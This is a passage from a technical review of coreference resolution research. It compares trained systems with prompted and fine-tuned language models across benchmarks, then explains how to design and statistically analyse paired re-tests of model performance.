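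The combined system takes Maverick's answer when Maverick links the pronoun to at least two other mentions in the document, and Llama's answer otherwise. This rule is based on the idea that trained systems are good at following the main characters of a text, while language models do better with things mentioned once or twice. The combination matched or beat both systems on every dataset in the table except OntoNotes and KnowRef. On GAP it scored 0.91, above Maverick's 0.88 and Llama's 0.77, so the two systems must fail on partly different pronouns.

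### Was the comparison fair?

Maverick had learned from thousands of annotated documents, and Llama had 32 examples. One could reasonably object that the experiment compares training with no training and provides little evidence about whether success on puzzles carries over to ordinary text.

For this reason, Maverick's lead on OntoNotes should count for less. But it also led on corpora that it had not trained on. OntoGUM follows the OntoNotes rules, and ARRAU shares some news articles with OntoNotes, so neither is fully independent. Its leads of 6 points on PreCo and 11 on GAP are better evidence. Differences in annotation guidelines also matter less here than in whole-document scoring, because both systems choose between two marked candidates.

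However, a result in the paper's appendix supports the objection. A version of Maverick trained on PreCo scored only 0.71 on the OntoNotes pronouns, well below Llama's 0.87. The advantage on ordinary text thus belongs to one system trained on one corpus, and may not extend to trained systems in general.

The formal assumption fails either way, since it is supposed to hold for any two systems and the original Maverick and Llama swap ranks. The experiment is much weaker evidence that language models are bad at ordinary pronouns. Llama got 84% to 88% of pronouns right on four of the five attested sets, and Porada and Cheung say that better prompts may exist and that they expect larger models to do better. Separating the effect of training from the effect of the material would require fine-tuning the same language model on annotated text as well as on puzzles.

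### Whole documents in 2025 and 2026

The CRAC shared task, an annual competition, comes close to that experiment. Systems find and group the mentions in whole documents, in corpora from many languages, and are ranked by their average CoNLL F1 over all the corpora. The organisers added a separate track for language models in 2025. In their report on that year's task, *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025) remark that Winograd-type tests give too narrow a view of coreference because they concentrate on common sense in carefully built sentences.

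The 2025 competition used 22 datasets in 17 languages. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) describes the next one, which used 27 datasets in 19 languages.

| Best entry of each kind | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained coreference system | 75.84 (CorPipe) | 77.11 (CorPipe) |
| Language model fine-tuned to write the annotations | 62.96 (Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters) | 74.32 (Gemma 3, 27 billion) |
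| Prompted language model | 61.74 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 46.19 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Organisers' baseline | 56.01 | 54.54 |

The winning CorPipe entry of 2026 combined seven copies of the system, with about 42 billion parameters in total. Unlike CorPipe, the Gemma entries reproduce the text with tags added, but CorPipe and the Gemma entries were both trained on the competition's data.

The gap between these two approaches shrank from almost 13 points to under three in a year, and Gemma came third overall, behind two versions of CorPipe. CorPipe's lead is larger on the 11 of 27 datasets that mark omitted pronouns, which are common in Spanish, Czech and other languages where the verb can make the subject clear. In the published scores, it leads by an average of 5.3 points on those datasets and 1.1 on the other 16. Its lead on the three English datasets is about 0.9. Omitted pronouns may not be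 the cause, because on one Hungarian dataset the two best language model entries scored about 10 points higher than CorPipe on omitted pronouns but still scored lower overall.

*Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* describes how the Gemma entry got there. Its developers first experimented with a 1-billion-parameter version, which scored 48.2 on the development data with the organisers' format. Shorter tags, simpler numbering and marking only the main word of each mention raised this to 54.4. Training for five passes over the data instead of one raised it to 60.2, and fine-tuning separately for each dataset raised it to 61.4. The final model, with 27 billion parameters, reached 75.6. Its size was probably the largest factor in that gain, although it also got more of the preceding text. Separate fine-tuning helped with conflicting guidelines, such as those of two French corpora that mark very different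 numbers of mentions.

The top scores are close because the official scoring rule is lenient and counts a mention as found if its main word is right. If the whole phrase has to match, Gemma falls from 74.3 to 41.8, while CorPipe falls only from 77.1 to 74.1. Gemma's developers trained it to mark main words because only those counted, so the drop is not evidence that it misinterpreted the phrases. But anyone who needs full phrases, for instance to extract facts from a document, would have to add another step or train Gemma differently.

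### Long texts and faithful copying

Whole documents require skills that Winograd problems don't test. In the corpus of French novels added in 2026, the first and last mentions of the longest-running entities are more than 11,000 words apart. Gemma processed documents six sentences at a time, with up to 3,072 tokens of already annotated text as context, which included the latest antecedent of nearly every mention. It performed well on the longest documents and beat CorPipe on Dutch novels, 77.4 to 74.7. Another fine-tuned entry, from the University of West Bohemia, used the same Gemma model for most datasets and had almost the same overall score, but it lost roughly 15 points on the documents with the longest-running entities.

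A language model that writes out its annotations also has to copy the text correctly. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution*, fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and found that the models often added or repeated words. One coreference score was about 89 excluding the damaged outputs and 59 including them. Gan and colleagues also report that Le and Ritter's code had discarded such outputs, so Le and Ritter's scores for prompted models may be too high. Having the model write only one cluster label at a time eliminated the copying errors.

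### Prompted models on the same documents

In 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below a baseline built on a multilingual version of BERT, and the organisers conclude that prompting alone was not enough. This result needs careful interpretation. The organisers call Haiku a frontier-level model, but it is the small model in Anthropic's range. For most datasets it was given three solved examples of up to 500 words each, and it had no training on the task.

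Much of the model's difficulty was in finding mentions. Averaged over the datasets, it found 54% of the annotated mentions, compared with 81% for the fine-tuned Gemma. It also did notably badly on omitted pronouns. A model given only three examples has little chance to learn what each of 27 corpora counts as a mention, so its score reflects both a lack of information about the task and a lack of ability.

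Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in 2025 with the same general approach. It could take up to 300,000 tokens of input, and its developers found that more examples gave better results. The data and prompts differ between the years, so the two scores do not show that prompted models got worse. Gemini beat CorPipe 80.2 to 69.8 on Ancient Hebrew, although it trailed on most other corpora. Novák and colleagues could not explain the Hebrew result. The Hebrew text is biblical, and a large model has probably seen many translations of it.

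There appear to be no published results on these corpora for the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 both date from 2025, and their results don't reliably indicate how well a current frontier model could do with a long prompt and the full guidelines.

### Pronouns that are not there

Winograd problems also don't test whether a model can detect that something needs resolving, because the pronoun is written out and the question identifies it. In Chinese, speakers often leave out a pronoun when the context makes clear who or what it refers to. For example, someone can answer "Did you see Bill today?" with the equivalent of "saw", leaving out both "I" and "him".

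Li, Chen and He (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?*, tested seven models, from a small Qwen3 to the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The test used 172 documents from the Chinese part of OntoNotes, containing 3,607 omitted pronouns. When the researchers marked where a pronoun was omitted and listed possible antecedents, the models answered 19% to 25% of the questions correctly. When they asked an open question instead, the models answered 25% to 32% correctly. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at finding where pronouns were omitted, with an F1 of only 38.

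The researchers also had the models translate 120 passages into English, which usually requires the omitted pronouns to be stated. Two native Chinese speakers judged the 269 omitted pronouns in the passages.

| Model | Plain text (%) | Told that pronouns are missing (%) | Gaps marked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35 | 34 | 43 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 40 | 40 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44 | 47 | 65 |
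| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 | 55 | 79 |
| o4-mini | 38 | 50 | 78 |

On plain text, no model translated even half of the missing pronouns correctly, and model size made little difference. With the gaps marked, both reasoning models got more than three quarters right, so they could evidently work out most of the references once they knew where to look. A general warning that pronouns were missing produced a good part of the gain. A test that always points out the pronoun, as the Winograd format does, would not have revealed this weakness.

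The low scores on the other tasks are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report no human scores, and they say that finding and classifying omitted pronouns is difficult even for trained linguists. In the multiple-choice version, the models tended to choose names and full noun phrases in conversations where the right answer was another pronoun or gap. The study also used the smaller versions of OpenAI's models to save money and left out the newest reasoning models. Reasoning helped a lot once the models looked for gaps, so stronger models might do considerably better.

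### Fragile, or catching up?

Porada's thesis draws two conclusions from this line of work. The first is that if two tests meant to measure the same ability rank systems differently, they lack what social scientists call convergent validity, and neither score alone supports a claim about the ability in general. The second is that the models are powerful yet fragile.

The competition results are more encouraging. In 2025 Novák and colleagues wrote that it seemed only a matter of time before language models dominated coreference too. They argued that CorPipe's developers had had years to tune it to this data, while researchers were only beginning to learn how to present the task to a language model. Their prediction largely held the following year. *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* concludes that language models have largely closed the gap, and attributes this to scale, better formats and fine-tuning.

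These positions conflict less than they seem to. Every corpus in the competition supplies both training and test documents, so a high score shows that a system can learn how one corpus annotates coreference and apply it to more text from the same source. That weakens any claim that language models are unsuited to the task. But it does not show how the fine-tuned Gemma would do on a corpus it had never seen, or whether its answers would hold up if the names were changed. It also does not justify using the Winograd problems to measure ordinary pronoun resolution, because the improvement came from training on annotated documents.

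Porada's conclusion about the models is more likely to become outdated than the conclusion about the tests. The newest language model compared with Maverick dates from 2024, and if a newer model made fewer mistakes on every test, the ranking would be less likely to change between tests. The conclusion about the tests is safer because it requires only one pair of systems whose order reverses from one test to another.

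The main open question is whether a strong model without coreference fine-tuning would now match trained systems on ordinary text. Porada and Cheung's 11 datasets would be a good test because their two-candidate format avoids the copying problem and most disputes over what counts as a mention. Running a current frontier model on them would take little more than a set of prompts.

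## Retraining competing systems on the same language model

The CorPipe and Gemma entries in the CRAC competition differ in design, size and language model, so comparing their scores does not show which of these made the difference. OntoNotes scores have the same problem, because teams usually build a new design on a newer language model than their rivals used, and often train it for longer.

Porada, Zou and Cheung (2024), in *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models*, tried to separate these causes by retraining older systems under the same conditions as newer ones. They chose five systems, each of which had the best published score when it came out:

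- C2F ("coarse to fine", 2018) considers many stretches of text as possible mentions, discards most of them with a quick score and compares the rest in pairs.
- S2E ("start to end", 2021) does the same but represents each stretch by its first and last tokens only, which saves memory.
- WLC ("word-level coreference", 2021) links single words, each the main word of a phrase, and works out the full phrases afterwards.
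- LingMess (2023) extends S2E with separate scoring components for different kinds of pair, such as a pronoun and a name.
- Link-Append (2023) has a language model write out the links as text, one sentence at a time.

### Reproducing the published scores

Porada and colleagues rewrote all five systems with one software library and checked that the new versions matched the published CoNLL F1 scores on the OntoNotes test set.

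| System | Published score | Reproduced score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2F | 76.9 | 77.1 | BERT-large |
| S2E | 80.3 | 80.4 | Longformer-large |
| WLC | 81.0 | 81.0 | RoBERTa-large |
| LingMess | 81.4 | 81.4 | Longformer-large |
| Link-Append | 83.3 | 83.3 | mT5-XXL |

For Link-Append they ran the weights that its developers had released, because they could not afford to train a model with 13 billion parameters.

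The first four systems use encoder models, and their scores span 4.5 points. Only S2E and LingMess share a language model, and they differ by 1.1 points. C2F's score of 76.9 also understates how well its design can perform. *Maverick* (Martinelli, Barba and Navigli, 2024) lists a 2020 version of C2F that scored 79.6 on the same test with SpanBERT-large in place of BERT-large. C2F had therefore made up more than half of the 4.5 points before LingMess existed.

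### Four systems on DeBERTa

Porada and colleagues then retrained the four encoder systems on the same language model, DeBERTa, without changing their other settings. With the large version of DeBERTa, the scores on the OntoNotes development set were 80.8 for C2F, 80.5 for S2E, 81.0 for WLC and 81.7 for LingMess.

The systems still differed in how long they had been trained, with 20 passes over the data for C2F in earlier work and 129 for LingMess. Porada and colleagues therefore tried 25, 50 and 125 passes for every system, along with four sizes for the layers added on top of the language model. They also let C2F train on the longest documents that fitted in memory, whereas earlier versions had cut documents to a few sentences. The table gives each system's results with its best settings. OntoNotes and OntoGUM scores are CoNLL F1, and GAP scores are F1.

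| System | OntoNotes, development | OntoGUM | GAP | Memory (GB) | Time per document (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2F | 81.2 | 66.9 | 78.1 | 8.7 | 129 |
| S2E | 80.5 | 65.9 | 79.9 | 2.7 | 45 |
| WLC | 81.1 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 2.8 | 47 |
| LingMess | 81.7 | 66.4 | 79.4 | 3.1 | 82 |

When retrained on the same language model, the oldest and newest designs differ by half a point on OntoNotes, and C2F beats S2E, which was designed to improve on it. Most of the change came from the language model. The longer training and other settings raised C2F by 0.4 points and WLC by 0.1, and did not improve the other two.

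However, the result depends on the size of the language model. With the smaller DeBERTa-base and the original settings, C2F scored 77.3 and LingMess 79.5, a gap of 2.2 points. C2F's shorter training may explain some of the gap, since Porada and colleagues did not report a tuned comparison at this size. LingMess's extra scoring components may also help more when the language model is weaker.

The most surprising result is that C2F, the oldest system, led with the large model on OntoGUM, the corpus that applies the OntoNotes rules to new genres. The paper concludes that C2F generalises best to new genres, but the evidence comes from one corpus and one size of language model. LingMess led on OntoGUM with DeBERTa-base, 64.3 to 63.5, and C2F came last on GAP's Wikipedia pronouns with the large model.

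The effect of the language model is much steadier. Moving from DeBERTa-base to DeBERTa-large, with the original settings, raised C2F by 3.5 points on OntoNotes and 3.4 on OntoGUM. The other three systems gained 1.9 to 2.2 points on OntoNotes and 2.1 on OntoGUM. So almost all of the improvement carried over to the new genres in OntoGUM, but the gap between the two corpora stayed at around 15 points for every system. The gains on GAP were smaller, from 1.7 points for C2F to none for LingMess.

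The newer designs are clearly more efficient. S2E needs less than a third of C2F's memory and about a third of its time. Porada and colleagues write that WLC is never the best trade-off between accuracy, time and memory. That seems too harsh on OntoNotes, where WLC is more accurate than S2E and needs fewer computing resources than the two systems that are more accurate than it.

### Whether half a point matters

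Porada and colleagues checked the differences with a permutation test, which estimates how often two equally good systems would show a gap at least as large as the observed one. In each round, the test swaps the two systems' outputs for each document with a probability of one half, then recomputes both scores. The p-value is the share of the 10,000 rounds in which the gap was at least as large as the real one, so 400 such rounds would give a p-value of 0.04.

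LingMess's half-point lead on OntoNotes and C2F's half-point lead on OntoGUM were significant at the study's threshold of p < 0.1, but the difference between C2F and WLC on OntoNotes was not.

The usual significance threshold is 0.05. At 0.1, two equally good systems will appear to differ one time in ten. Four systems make six pairs, and six independent tests would give at least one false alarm 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). The pairs overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide, but the paper mentions no correction for the number of comparisons. The test also doesn't account for the somewhat different score each design would get if it were trained again from a different random start. The paper reports one score per system, so a difference of half a point in either direction is close to a tie.

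A more common mistake would be to credit DeBERTa with the 4.3 points between C2F's published 76.9, a test-set score, and its new 81.2, a development-set score. The two sets contain different documents, and Martinelli and colleagues note that their own systems always score higher on the development set. It is reasonable to compare the gap between two systems on one set with their gap on the other, and the drop from 4.5 points to 0.5 comes from such a comparison. Any measure of a language model's effect on a single system should use two scores from the same set, as with C2F's rise from 76.9 to 79.6.

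Porada and colleagues conclude that the choice of language model explains most, but not all, of the gains of the previous five years. The evidence supports this well for the four encoder systems at the larger size. Porada's thesis repeats the experiment with the same five systems and calls the problem poor discriminant validity, meaning that a measure of one thing also picks up another. Researchers have used OntoNotes scores to compare designs, but the scores also rise with the quality of the language model.

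### Systems that write their answers

Link-Append needs a language model that can generate text, so it cannot run on DeBERTa. Porada and colleagues could match it to the encoder systems only by size. It scored 66.2 on the OntoNotes development set with a 582-million-parameter mT5 and 66.5 with a 1.2-billion-parameter mT5. The encoder systems in the table above have between 452 and 664 million parameters and score about 15 points higher. Even with the smaller mT5, Link-Append took 52 seconds per document.

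A 15-point gap probably exaggerates the general difference. mT5 is a multilingual model, so English gets only part of its capacity, while DeBERTa is an English model. Link-Append also improves unusually sharply with size. It scored 78.0 on the development set with about 3 billion parameters and 83.3 on the test set with 13 billion. ASP, another system that generates its answers, does far better at a small size, scoring 80.2 on the test set with a 770-million-parameter Flan-T5. The published LingMess, which has 590 million parameters, scored 81.4.

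In Porada and colleagues' comparison of larger models, LingMess with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa scored 82.5 on the test set, the same as ASP with an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. So an encoder system can reach that score with about a seventh of the parameters. But DeBERTa and Flan-T5 were trained on different texts and tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generating answers as text. Link-Append at full size had the highest score in the study, and Porada and colleagues had no encoder of that size to compare it with.

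The study calls ASP and Link-Append "decoder-based", which could mislead a reader who thinks of chat assistants. ASP and Link-Append use Flan-T5 and mT5, which have an encoder that processes the whole input and a decoder that writes the output. The study did not test prompting or models that only process text from left to right, and it trained every system on one English corpus.

### Maverick's advantage depends on the encoder

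Maverick, the trained system that beat Llama on attested text, was not among the five. It scored 83.6 on the OntoNotes test set with about 500 million parameters, slightly higher than Link-Append, which has 13 billion. It also scored 2.2 points higher than the published LingMess, but Maverick uses a version of DeBERTa and LingMess used Longformer.

For their own controlled comparison, Martinelli and colleagues built one version of Maverick that links mentions as S2E does and another that links them as LingMess does. These versions differ from S2E and LingMess mainly in how they find mentions, predicting first where a mention starts and then where it ends, and in how they train that step.

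| Encoder | S2E | Maverick, S2E linking | LingMess | Maverick, LingMess linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | 78.3 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| Longformer-large | 80.3 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 81.0 |

Maverick's changes add almost three points on DeBERTa-base but make no clear difference on Longformer, where one version is slightly ahead and the other slightly behind. The gain from the design depends on the language model, so the score can't be split into a fixed number of points for each.

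The comparison is also weak on the DeBERTa side because the older systems, S2E and LingMess, may have had poor settings. Martinelli and colleagues trained them with the official scripts, which were written for Longformer. They used DeBERTa-base because the older systems needed too much memory to train with DeBERTa-large on their 24-gigabyte graphics card.

Porada and colleagues had larger GPUs, and their results suggest that Maverick keeps some of its advantage at larger model sizes. On the test set, Maverick scores 83.6, which is 1.1 points above LingMess with a DeBERTa three times as large. But Maverick uses DeBERTa-v3, a later release trained with a different method, so the language model may again be the cause of the gap. There appears to be no published score for a tuned LingMess on the large DeBERTa-v3.

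One Maverick experiment isolates a design choice much better. It uses another version of the system, which goes through the mentions in order and adds each one to an existing cluster or starts a new one. With DeBERTa-large, this version scored 79.6 when it compared each mention with a single summary of each cluster, as earlier systems of this type had done, and 83.5 when it compared the mention with all the members of each cluster. The difference is 3.9 points, so design can clearly matter. However, the simpler version with S2E's linking method scored 83.4 on the same encoder, so the new comparison method fixed a weakness of systems that build clusters step by step but hardly raised the best score.

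### One design with many language models

Straka (2025), in *CorPipe at CRAC 2025*, instead kept the design of CorPipe, the competition winner, and changed the underlying language model. The scores are CoNLL F1 on the competition's development data, averaged over 22 datasets in 17 languages and at least three training runs. The last row shows a different system, Stanza, a Stanford language toolkit whose coreference component descends from WLC.

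| System and encoder | Longest input (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CorPipe, umT5-xxl | 2,560 | 77.0 |
| CorPipe, umT5-xl | 2,560 | 75.7 |
| CorPipe, umT5-xl | 512 | 73.4 |
| CorPipe, mT5-large | 2,560 | 73.3 |
| CorPipe, XLM-RoBERTa-large | 512 | 71.9 |
| CorPipe, mT5-large | 512 | 70.7 |
| Stanza, XLM-RoBERTa-large | 512 | 69.4 |

CorPipe scored only 68.0 with the base-sized XLM-RoBERTa, so changing the language model can change the same system's score by nine points. Input length also confounds the comparison. mT5-large beats XLM-RoBERTa-large when it can take in 2,560 tokens at once but loses when both are limited to 512.

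These figures give a rough breakdown of CorPipe's lead over Stanza in 2025. A single CorPipe model using umT5-xl was 6.3 points ahead. Limiting its input to 512 tokens removes 2.3 of those points, and replacing umT5-xl with Stanza's language model removes another 1.5. CorPipe's design could explain at most the remaining 2.5 points, unless some parts of it work better with the larger model. Some of the 2.5 points may also come from training. At least in the 2026 competition, Stanza's developers froze the language model and trained a small add-on, while CorPipe's training adjusts the whole encoder.

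The 2026 results contain a similar pair. Novák and colleagues report 67.0 for Stanza and 67.6 for DAggerCoref, which has a quite different three-stage design. Both use XLM-RoBERTa-large, and both scored well below the 72.3 of CorPipe with mT5-large. This was not a controlled experiment, and the systems' training also differed, but it fits the pattern in Porada and colleagues' results, where systems using the same encoder had similar scores.

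### Fine-tuned large models

None of these comparisons includes the fine-tuned Gemma that came within three points of CorPipe in 2026. *CorPipe at CRAC 2026* (Straka, 2026) reports test scores for CorPipe trained with four encoders, which allows a comparison by size. The scores range from 69.2 with the smallest encoder to 76.0 with the largest. With a 1.6-billion-parameter encoder, CorPipe scored 74.8, slightly above the 74.3 of the best Gemma entry, which has 27 billion parameters.

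This result resembles the one for LingMess and ASP and has the same limits. The developers of the Gemma entry stored the model's weights at reduced precision, trained an add-on of 488 million parameters and made about 6,000 updates in large batches. Their system also had to reproduce the text with its tags. Straka trained CorPipe's full encoder with 150,000 updates in small batches. Any of these differences, or Gemma itself, could have lowered the Gemma entry's score.

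Two experiments from 2025 come closer to controlling for the language model. Gan and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning the same Llama and Qwen models. Both methods had the model answer questions, so the work does not compare a language model that writes its answers with a trained coreference system. Straka tried CorPipe with T5Gemma, an encoder-decoder model that its developers adapted from an earlier Gemma. The best version scored 74.4 on the development data, about a point below umT5-xl. A model from the Gemma family therefore gave CorPipe no advantage, but T5Gemma differs too much from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for this result to show how Gemma 3 would do.

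Two existing systems, Link-Append and CorPipe, can use the same language model, mT5-XXL. Link-Append uses the whole model to write its answers, while CorPipe can use the encoder half to classify words and link mentions. Training both on the same corpus would directly test the effect of changing how answers are produced, with the pretrained model held nearly constant. None of these studies has run this test.

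## How to run a re-test that changes one factor at a time

In a re-test of a benchmark score, the experimenter runs a system under two conditions that differ in one respect and compares the results item by item. The missing comparison of Link-Append and CorPipe needs the same kind of design. Most of the work is done before running any model.

### The claim and the items

A testable claim specifies the system, the material, the change and the result that would refute it. "The model understands pronouns" is too vague to test because it specifies none of these. A testable version is "Giving the characters in Winograd problems new names of the same gender lowers this model's accuracy by less than three points," which also makes clear which items the experimenter needs to write.

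The claim needs a limit, such as three points, because no finite test can show that a change has no effect at all. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies this idea to models whose behaviour may have shifted after further training. When its method detects no shift, it also gives the largest shift it could have missed.

The new version of each item should differ from the original only in the factor under test, but an edit can change other things too. Inserting a relative clause also lengthens the sentence, and adding a second person also puts more words between a pronoun and its antecedent. A control version can separate these side effects from the factor under test. To find out whether a second person confuses a model, the experimenter can add a sentence about a customer to one copy of a text and an equally long sentence about the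 weather to another. The difference in accuracy between the two copies is then the effect of mentioning the customer.

The number of items depends on how many answers are likely to change. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, worked this out for a related problem, checking whether a compressed model has become less accurate. If accuracy really stays the same, the standard error of the measured difference (its typical size by chance) is √(f/n), where n is the number of items and f is the share that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of size d at the usual 5% significance level, a test therefore needs roughly

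n = 7.84 × f / d²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If 15% of the items change, 240 items are enough to detect a drop of seven points, but a drop of three points takes about 1,300. With the 273 Winograd problems, the smallest drop that a test could reliably detect would be about 6.6 points.

### Checking the items with people

People should answer the items before any model does. Each person should see only one version of an item, since someone who has just solved the original will probably repeat the answer. People also need the option of calling a sentence ambiguous. The crowd workers in Abdou and colleagues' experiment didn't have that option, and the later ambiguity check covered only the problems that the majority got wrong. People who guess at an ambiguous sentence will give the expected answer about half the time, so the problems that the majority got right probably still included some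 ambiguous ones.

Rating how natural each sentence sounds takes little extra time and lets testers check later whether a model fails mainly on the awkward ones.

The experimenter should decide which items to discard before looking at any model's results, and should discard both versions of an item together. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 200 Winograd problems to several models, inspected every problem that at least one model got wrong, and removed five. This is a quicker way to find wrong answer keys, but it is risky in a matched test. If the new wording causes more errors, the experimenter will inspect more of the reworded items, and discarding some of them may hide part of the effect.

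### What to hold fixed

Both versions of the test need the same model, prompt, scoring rule and settings. This is easy with a model on the experimenter's own computer but harder with a commercial model, which the provider may change at any time. *MC-CXR* (2026), a benchmark of chest X-rays, reports that in May 2026 the programming interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google returned only a model's general name, with no identifier for a fixed version. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months and found that a change to the service in November 2024 shifted one model's accuracy within a day. It advises researchers to report the exact version name and the date of every test.

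An experimenter who runs the originals on Monday and the new versions on Thursday may end up measuring the effect of a model update between the two runs. Running both versions in the same session, in random order, largely removes this risk.

Commercial systems can also include hidden instructions, filters and search tools. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers then cannot tell whether the language model or another component produced a result. A hidden prompt that stays the same for both versions of an item cannot by itself make their results differ, but it may make the model more or less sensitive to the change. The result therefore applies to the whole product as it was on the test date. Models with public weights avoid most of these problems.

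Keeping the visible prompt fixed also limits the result to that prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied tests in which one model marks another's answers. The usual standard errors, which ignored the wording of the prompt and the choice of marking model, were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding items does not solve this, because it only makes the result for one prompt more precise. To support a claim about the model in general, the re-test must run both versions of every item under each of several prompts.

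### How often answers change by themselves

A model can answer the same item differently on two runs. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions with identical settings. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, but 1.3% of the results still switched between right and wrong. Different software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%, because tiny rounding errors can change the model's choice when two options are nearly tied.

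Random sampling adds far more variation between runs. If a model picks the right candidate for an item 90% of the time, two runs on the same text will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A stability of 82% on such items would therefore be no evidence that the rewording had any effect.

The solution is to run each version at least twice. Let p be the chance of a right answer on the original item and q the chance on the new version. The two versions disagree with a probability of p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the original disagree with a probability of 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new version with 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

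excess disagreement = average over items of (p − q)²

This is zero only if the change doesn't affect the model's chances on any item. Both versions need repeated runs because unusual wording may make the answers less consistent as well as less accurate.

Repeats also make the accuracy figures more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score. More repeats can remove at most two thirds of the original variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

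Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to save compute, unless that is the setting of interest, because it can change the score. Suppose a model's chances of answering two-choice questions correctly are spread evenly between one third and one. Its expected score is 67% with ordinary sampling but 75% at temperature zero, where it always gets a question right if its chance was above one half.

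### A made-up example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter has 400 independent two-choice items in an original and a reworded version, and a model gives these results:

| | Reworded version right | Reworded version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 296 | 44 | 340 |
| **Original wrong** | 16 | 44 | 60 |
| **Total** | 312 | 88 | 400 |

Accuracy falls from 85% (340/400) to 78% (312/400). The model is right both times on 296 items and wrong both times on 44. With only two candidates, a model that is wrong both times has given the same answer twice, so stability is (296 + 44)/400, or 85%. If some replies had named neither candidate, the experimenter would have to compare the actual answers.

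Only the 60 items whose result changed help show whether accuracy fell, because the other 340 had the same result both times. If the rewording made no difference to accuracy, each of the 60 would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. The expected split would be 30 losses and 30 gains, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. The actual split was 44 losses and 16 gains, which is 3.6 standard deviations away.

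McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, puts this into one number. With b for the losses and c for the gains, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (44 − 16)² / 60 = 13.07

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and 13.07 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, a "continuity correction" that makes the test slightly stricter. Here the correction gives 12.15 and a p-value of about 0.0005. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the corrected form to compare two scoring methods on the same sentences. When only a couple of dozen items change, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer.

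The size of the drop matters more than the p-value. Its standard error is

√{ [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n } = √[ (0.15 − 0.0049) / 400 ] = 0.019

The 95% interval is 7 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.3 to 10.7 points.

A common mistake is to treat the two accuracy scores as coming from two separate sets of 400 items. The resulting interval, 1.6 to 12.4 points, is too wide because it allows for one set being harder by chance, which cannot happen when the items match. With 200 items and the same percentages, this mistake would change the conclusion, because the unpaired interval (−0.6 to 14.6 points) would include zero and the paired interval (1.7 to 12.3 points) would not.

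Pairing and repeated answers work well together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, considers a coding test with 164 questions on which models score about 50%. Two models have to differ by 11 points to be significantly different without pairing and by 8 with it. Pairing and averaging over many answers lower this to between 2 and 4 points. (Averaged scores are fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies, and the experimenter instead uses the standard error of the item-by-item differences.)

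In the example, suppose that a second run changes 16 answers (4%) on the originals and 24 (6%) on the reworded items, an average of 5%. The two versions disagree on 15% of items, so the excess disagreement is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. The excess would be the same if the rewording had completely reversed the model's answer on 40 items and had no effect on the others.

### Results by type

The average drop of seven points could come from a large effect on some items and none on others. Suppose 200 of the items are about people, with 14 losses and 10 gains, and 200 are about objects, with 30 losses and 6 gains. Accuracy falls by 2 points on the items about people (95% interval −2.8 to 6.8) and by 12 points on the items about objects (6.4 to 17.6).

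To show that the groups differ, the experimenter has to test the difference between their drops. It isn't enough that one drop is significant and the other is not. Here the difference is 10 points, with an interval of 2.6 to 17.4, so the groups do differ, although by how much is very uncertain.

Testing many types makes false alarms more likely. Holm's method corrects for this by checking the p-values in order, starting with the smallest. With five comparisons, the first has to be below 0.05/5, the second below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, applies such a correction to every comparison between models, including any that a researcher might prefer not to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired analysis from two models to any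 number.

### Sentences that belong together

The calculations above assume 400 independent items. Winograd problems usually come in pairs, or twins, and a model's results on twins are related. The same totals can then give quite different intervals. Suppose that the 400 items are 200 pairs of twins:

| How the 44 losses and 16 gains are arranged | 95% interval for the drop (points) |
|---|---|
| 22 pairs lose both answers and 8 gain both | 1.7 to 12.3 |
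| 44 pairs lose one answer and 16 gain one | 3.3 to 10.7 |
| 16 pairs lose one answer and gain the other, and 28 lose one | 4.6 to 9.4 |

In the last arrangement, one twin goes from right to wrong and the other from wrong to right. This happens when the special word doesn't affect which candidate the model picks but the rewording does.

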